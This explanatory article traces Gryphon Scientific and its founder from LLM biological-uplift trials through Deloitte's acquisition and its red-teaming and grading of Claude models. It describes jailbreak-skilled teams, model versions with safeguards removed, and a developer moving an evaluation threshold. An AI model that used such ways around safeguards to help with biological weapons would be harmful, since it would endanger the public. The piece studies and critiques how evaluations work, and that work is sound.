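Across both models, the teams with an LLM scored 0.22 points lower than those without one, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.64). On operations, the teams with model A led by 0.88 points, presumably the advantage Casagrande had in mind. But a gap that large would occur about one time in seven even if the model made no difference (p = 0.14), and the teams with model B did slightly worse than those with no model. The final data therefore don't support "significantly better" in the statistical sense. He may have been working from earlier scores, which the judges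 revised after discussing the plans. The final data do support the other half of his account, that the models made no significant difference to the science.

The result doesn't show that the models were harmless either. The study was only large enough to detect a difference of about one point, and detecting 0.22 points would have taken a sample ten times the size. The makeup of a team seemed to matter more than whether it had a model. The best plan came from an extra team of people skilled at getting around AI safeguards, and their score came mainly from reading published papers carefully. Model A also refused many questions, which sent its users back to web search. Gryphon's testers had worked with a less restricted version of Claude, which may partly explain why they were more alarmed than RAND's result would suggest.

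On January 31, 2024, OpenAI reported a larger trial in *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*. It randomly assigned 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students to use either the internet alone or the internet and GPT-4. Gryphon wrote the five tasks and the scoring rubrics. One of Gryphon's experts did the first round of grading without knowing which answers came from people who had used the model.

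On a ten-point scale for accuracy, the experts' average was 0.88 points higher with GPT-4, and the students' was 0.25 points higher. Neither difference was statistically significant, and OpenAI concluded that the model gave "at most a mild uplift". Only the experts had a research version that did not refuse dangerous questions, so the trial can't show whether GPT-4 helps experts more than students. Answers written with the model also scored higher for completeness, but this may only be because LLMs tend to write long answers.

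Gryphon contributed to both studies. It helped design RAND's and supplied 18 of the 45 people who played attackers and two of the eight judges. Neither study produced an alarming result, although someone might suspect a firm that sells advice on biological risk of tilting the results toward alarm.

### Hands-on skill

Both studies tested plans on paper and left out the laboratory work. In November 2023, before either study appeared, Semafor interviewed Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University, who has talked to scientists from the former American and Soviet biological weapons programs. She said that predictions about new technologies tend to ignore the difficulties users face, and argued that each stage of making a biological weapon takes different, highly trained specialists. In her view, an AI model might one day replace some of their work, but it could not replace tacit knowledge,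 the practical skill people gain in a laboratory and can't fully write down. She thought this mattered especially in biology because living material is fragile.

Semafor also quoted Casagrande, who said that the models were developing "extremely, extremely fast" and were far more capable in science than he had expected. This doesn't really answer her point about what a person can do with the models' knowledge, because he was talking about the knowledge itself. The closest evidence in his statement is his colleague's rating of the models' troubleshooting, a skill laboratory workers often learn from each other. But an experienced virologist can recognize good advice that a novice may not be able to recognize or carry out. Casagrande's own gain-of-function assessment had found that human error was the main source of risk even in laboratories with trained staff.

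The first laboratory evidence slightly supported his view. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a 2024 pilot in which Claude gave participants no measurable uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well, including those with only the internet. Anthropic took their performance as a sign that tacit knowledge might be less of a barrier than many people thought. However, the pilot had only eight participants, and the procedures were basic.

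A much larger trial supports Ben Ouagrham-Gormley. In the summer of 2025, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). They worked alone on five tasks that modeled how scientists make a virus from its genetic sequence. Half had only the internet, and the other half also had the leading LLMs with their safety filters turned off. Only four of the 77 people with LLMs completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without.

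More than nine in ten people in both groups failed, which suggests that a lack of information was not their main obstacle. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single LLM, which fits the idea that people learn laboratory skills partly by watching.

The models did seem to help somewhat. The LLM group got further at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. Pooling all the tasks, they estimated that an LLM made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6. A small uplift is therefore likely and a very large one unlikely, at least for novices using that summer's models.

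### The one-year forecast

Casagrande suggested in December 2023 that models able to help with misuse might exist within about a year. The evidence from 2024 doesn't support this. OpenAI's trial found little uplift, and Anthropic's laboratory pilot found none. In March 2025, Anthropic reported that its newest model gave novices some uplift in a small study, but even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail.

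Developers changed their assessments a few months later. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added stricter safeguards because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training make such weapons. It also ran trials in which people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Anthropic reported that participants with Claude 4 models scored much higher than those with only the internet, and that their plans had substantially fewer critical failures. OpenAI warned in June that its next models might help even people with no scientific background, according to Fortune (2025). Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025) reported that in July the company began treating ChatGPT Agent as having "High" capability in biology.

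If the forecast was about planning, Casagrande was early by perhaps half a year, and Anthropic's estimate of two to three years was closer. However, the companies' safeguards were precautions against a danger they couldn't rule out but hadn't shown to exist.

He expected the change because he thought the models would make fewer errors and people would learn to use them better. Neither had made much difference in the laboratory by the summer of 2025. The LLMs in Hong and colleagues' trial still frequently gave wrong answers on the task that required the most exact technical detail. Only one task had enough successes to check whether experience with LLMs mattered, and there the more experienced users did not clearly benefit more from access to one.

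Casagrande was still concerned in April 2025, when he spoke on a panel in Washington (Brookings transcript, *Building Resilience*, 2025). Sella Nevo of RAND cited a new test on which the latest models had outscored virologists in their own specialties, but added that there might be real-world barriers the test didn't capture. Casagrande said he agreed with "basically everything" Nevo had said. He wanted safety standards for the industry and a US government that bought only from AI companies that could show their models were relatively safe. Otherwise, he argued, competitors could save money by skipping the safety work and sell models nearly as capable.

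The models' help is easier to see in work done at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to LLMs raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. That is a little more than a threefold increase; the paper's figure of 4.16 times more accurate is a ratio of odds. The models gave no advantage on one set of tasks, for which every participant had received the key scientific paper. The researchers suspected that this had removed the need to search the literature, so part of the uplift may come from helping novices find the right source.

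Experts still disagree about the risk. David Relman, who had criticized Gryphon's gain-of-function assessment in 2016, tested a chatbot for an AI company in the summer of 2025 and found its answers "chilling", according to The New York Times. Gustavo Palacios, a virologist at Mount Sinai in New York, doubted that an amateur could build a virus and compared the task to reassembling a Swiss watch. He worried more about experienced people using AI, whom most of these trials did not test. The Times also reported that Indian police arrested a physician in August 2025 on suspicion of trying to extract a toxin for an attack. An investigator said the physician had consulted ChatGPT and Google's AI search. OpenAI replied that, judging by public reports, he had asked for information that was already online.

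The laboratory trial used models from mid-2025, and developers have released much stronger ones since, so it is a poor guide to what a novice could do at the end of 2026. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft jointly warned Congress about AI and biological weapons, according to Fortune's *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry* (2026). That September Anthropic said it had stopped some suspicious users, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. Developers have also begun to worry about AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as answering questions. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's safety body, says in *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) that agents may soon be able to coordinate specialized biological software. Gryphon's questions in 2023 tested only what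 a chatbot could tell a person, who would still have had to do the work.

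## Why did Deloitte buy the firm, and what has he done there?

On April 29, 2024, Deloitte (2024) announced that its consulting arm had acquired "substantially all of the assets" of Gryphon Scientific. Gryphon's scientists, programmers and policy specialists joined Deloitte's government and public services practice. A trade report by Edwards (2024) described the price as "an undisclosed sum".

A buyer that acquires a company's assets rather than the company itself takes over agreed items, such as contracts, software and data, and usually offers jobs to the staff. The old company still exists in law and keeps whatever the buyer left behind, often including debts and legal claims. If Deloitte had bought the company itself, it would have taken on all of Gryphon's liabilities, including unknown ones. The drawback of an asset purchase for a government contractor is that federal agencies must agree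 before a contract passes to a new owner. Deloitte did not say what "substantially all" left out.

### The stated reasons

Deloitte wanted Gryphon's expertise in biosecurity, laboratory safety, data science and emergency preparedness, and it described the firm as "at the forefront of AI safety". Beth Meagher, who leads Deloitte's federal health business, said the purchase would add to what the company could offer federal agencies. The two teams were to develop uses of AI in health through Deloitte's Federal Health AI Accelerator. Casagrande said joining Deloitte would further Gryphon's mission of tackling critical problems in the life sciences. He didn't say why the firm needed a larger owner or why it sold when it did.

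All of this comes from a press release, in which neither party had reason to mention money or disagreements. The independent evidence is thin but fits Deloitte's emphasis on federal clients. Washington Technology's *Deloitte acquires public health research firm* reported that Gryphon had received about $5.5 million in unclassified federal prime contracts over the previous 12 months, nearly all of it from the departments of Homeland Security, Health and Human Services, and Defense. The figure leaves out classified work, subcontracts and private clients such as AI developers, so Gryphon's total revenue may have been much higher. Gryphon was still a small firm, and Deloitte probably wanted its specialists more than its income. Gryphon was also a founding member of the consortium attached to the US AI Safety Institute, a government body, which gave it some standing in a new field.

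### Casagrande's position

Casagrande was still Gryphon's managing director in November 2023. He signed his Senate statement that December as executive chair, and Deloitte called him founder and executive chairman when it bought the firm. By January 2026 he was managing director for health security at Deloitte, according to his speaker page for CES, the annual technology trade show in Las Vegas. Many senior staff at Deloitte hold the title of managing director, which at Gryphon had meant leading a firm of a few dozen people.

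Deloitte presented his half-hour CES session on January 7, which was about industry, government and researchers working together on ethical AI. The speaker page describes him as a leader in developing methods to make advanced AI models and "biodesign tools" safer. Biodesign tools are programs that help scientists design biological molecules or organisms. The page is promotional and names no particular project. Apart from the session, his clearest public contribution since the sale was on a Brookings panel in April 2025, where he argued for industry safety standards.

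Deloitte says that the former Gryphon team's work continues, though most of the projects it describes date from before the sale. One project it describes as ongoing is for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. In 2021 the team surveyed clinical laboratories across the country to learn whether they could take on extra testing in an emergency, and it has since been helping the agency use the results to plan how to work with those laboratories. Deloitte names seven staff members on this project, including Corey Meyer, who defended the gain-of-function assessment alongside Casagrande in 2016, but not Casagrande himself.

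### Testing for OpenAI and Anthropic

The best-documented work since the sale is on AI models. Developers describe it in system cards, the reports they publish on a new model's abilities and risks.

Two OpenAI system cards from later in 2024 still credit Gryphon. For GPT-4o, OpenAI and Gryphon designed questions and scoring rubrics covering the main stages of creating a biological threat. OpenAI randomly assigned experts and novices to use the internet, the ordinary model or a research version that did not refuse to answer. This fixed a flaw in the earlier GPT-4 trial, which gave such a version only to the experts. OpenAI tested its o1 models with 50 questions about solving problems from real laboratory work. The questions came from virologists and molecular biologists whom Gryphon had found. The o1 models did only slightly better than the preview version. OpenAI doesn't date Gryphon's part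 in either evaluation, so the firm may have finished it before Deloitte took over.

Anthropic's cards credit Deloitte and give much more detail. Deloitte graded the plans from Anthropic's two-day acquisition trials. Anthropic compared people who had a version of Claude without safeguards with people who had only the internet, because the internet is the easiest alternative to get. Deloitte designed a separate trial and its rubric for Claude Opus 4.5. In that trial, people with doctoral-level expertise wrote a laboratory protocol for a difficult virus.

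Anthropic expressed uplift as a ratio, the average score with Claude divided by the average score without it:

| Model | Deloitte's part | Uplift | Anthropic's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | Graded the plans | about 2.1 | 2.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025) | Graded the plans | 1.70 | 2.8 |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Graded the plans | 2.53 | 2.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Designed the trial and rubric | 1.97 | 2.0 |

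In the acquisition trials, Anthropic thought that uplift of up to 2.8 kept the risk acceptable and that 5 or more would add significant risk. In the virology trial, a ratio above 2 was meant only as an important sign that models were improving.

Every model stayed below its threshold, but some margins are too small to mean much. In the Opus 4 trial, according to Anthropic, groups of 8 to 10 people averaged 63% with the model and 25% without it. If the group without it had averaged 22%, the ratio would have passed 2.8. Anthropic sensibly treated the result as inconclusive and released the model with stricter safeguards. The virology trial was even closer. Anthropic reported an average of 0.668 with Opus 4.5, and about 0.01 more would have brought the ratio to 2.

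The ratio also depends heavily on the rubric. Anthropic's system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet reported an uplift of about 2.1 for that model. Three months later, Anthropic reported that its uplift was 1.53 under Deloitte's updated rubric. The new rubric may well be better, but the revision seems to have moved the result by about 0.6, twice the distance between Opus 4 and the threshold.

Every participant in these acquisition trials, with or without Claude, made at least one mistake that would have made their plan fail. Anthropic also acknowledged that writing a plan is a much weaker test than carrying it out.

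Few other developers were running trials of this kind. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven companies in July 2025 and credited only Anthropic with running one. OpenAI had run similar trials on GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so the comparison presumably covered only newer models.

### Red-teaming and automated tests

Deloitte's biosecurity specialists also spent three days questioning Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and did the same with the Claude 4 models. They found 3.7 Sonnet sometimes more accurate than its predecessor but still prone to critical errors. They noted "substantially increased risk" from Opus 4 in some parts of acquiring a weapon, though it made errors that would have stopped many people from succeeding. In June 2026, a Deloitte panel helped red-team Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic reported that the panel found it more capable overall, more realistic and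 better at criticizing its own ideas than the previous model, Mythos Preview. Across all the red-teaming, reviewers still complained that it favored needlessly complicated designs and was too optimistic about its first plans.

Deloitte also worked on tests that Anthropic could reuse. Its staff wrote 33 questions about biological weapons, and Anthropic compared the models' answers with those of people at three levels of training. Anthropic's threshold was for a model to match or beat the experts on more than 80% of the questions. Opus 4 beat the experts on 17 of them. Anthropic considered the scoring unreliable because people graded the answers by hand. There is a small sign of this in its own reports, which list Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score as 17 in one and 18 in the next.

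Deloitte also built long virology tasks that a model works through by itself, with Signature Science, Gryphon's partner on the gain-of-function study, and the nonprofit SecureBio. Anthropic regarded a score above 80% as a sign of concern. It reported about 70% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on one task in February 2025, and 81% and 94% for Mythos Preview on two tasks in April 2026. Mythos 5 later scored 77% on one of those two tasks, which Anthropic attributed to shorter answers that left out small steps that earn points under the rubric, rather than a loss of ability.

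These tasks are easy to repeat, so they are useful when a developer skips the human trials. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (September 2025) describes no uplift study or red-teaming by outside experts for that model. Anthropic relied on automated tests, including the shared virology tasks, and on comparison with Opus 4, which already had the stricter safeguards.

Anthropic credits all of this to Deloitte or its staff as a group. Casagrande led the firm that began the work for Anthropic in 2023, and his CES biography lists AI safety among his current interests, so he may well have been involved. But the cards don't show which trials, if any, he designed, graded or supervised.

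### A contractor testing its client's models

Gryphon had worked for a client with a stake in the answer before, when it did the gain-of-function assessment for NIH. It released its full draft, so Lynn Klotz could rework the numbers. Outsiders can't do that with the AI trials. Anthropic has good reason to keep the participants' plans and the detailed rubrics private, because they could help an attacker, but readers then have to depend on its summary. Deloitte's staff wrote a detailed report on the three days of red-teaming on the Claude 4 models, and Anthropic published a paragraph of findings.

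Anthropic also withholds some thresholds and results as sensitive, but it shares its complete assessment with its outside red-teamers, which gives Deloitte a chance to notice a misleading summary. Anthropic doesn't say whether Deloitte could object in public. In 2023 it left Casagrande free to brief officials on his team's findings.

Deloitte's grades helped push Anthropic into stricter safeguards for Opus 4, so they don't look like the lenient grades one might expect from a contractor that wants more work. Hvylya's *A Bioweapons Scare in a Hotel Room*, which draws on reporting by TIME, describes how Anthropic held back Claude 3.7 Sonnet for ten days in February 2025 after a controlled trial suggested that the model could help terrorists make biological weapons. Deloitte presumably graded this trial. Hiding from the graders which plans came from people with access to the model would guard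 against bias toward leniency or alarm. OpenAI did this for the first round of grading in its GPT-4 trial, but Anthropic's descriptions of the acquisition trials don't mention it.

The more serious problem seems to be that even a perfectly impartial grader doesn't control what counts as a bad result. For the virology trial in November 2025, Anthropic set a threshold in addition to the ratio. An average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures out of a possible 18 would be an important signal. People using Opus 4.5 averaged 5.8. In April 2026 Anthropic reported a trial of the same kind, without naming its designer, in which people using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3. That would have crossed the old threshold, but by then Anthropic had lowered it to 1.8.

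Anthropic had reasons for the change. It had warned in November that the original threshold was very conservative and might move, because even one critical failure would probably ruin a protocol. It also noted in April that the task involved a method already in the scientific literature. Both points are fair, and Anthropic had other evidence for judging the model. Still, the company being tested moved the threshold in the direction that suited it, and hiring an outside firm to design or grade the trial doesn't prevent this.

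Hired experts' opinions may also be starting to matter more than test scores. A commentary on a later system card, *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, complains that Anthropic's tests for help with novel weapons have become "largely vibe checks" because the models keep getting top scores on the formal tests. Outsiders can compare a score with a threshold, but Anthropic's report gives the Deloitte panel's verdict on Mythos 5 in one sentence, without a number.

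The accounting profession has long had rules about this kind of conflict. In its announcement of the Gryphon deal, Deloitte notes that public accounting rules may prevent it from offering some services to "attest clients", meaning companies whose accounts it audits or otherwise vouches for. The rules exist because a firm that earns other fees from a company may be reluctant to criticize its books. They apply to financial reports but don't cover tests of AI models.

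A simpler safeguard is for the evaluator to publish its own results. SecureBio has done this for what appears to be an unreleased OpenAI model, comparing the model's scores with those of other models and human experts. Deloitte could also publish its average grades, the number of critical failures and any disagreement with its client's description of the results, without revealing anything dangerous.
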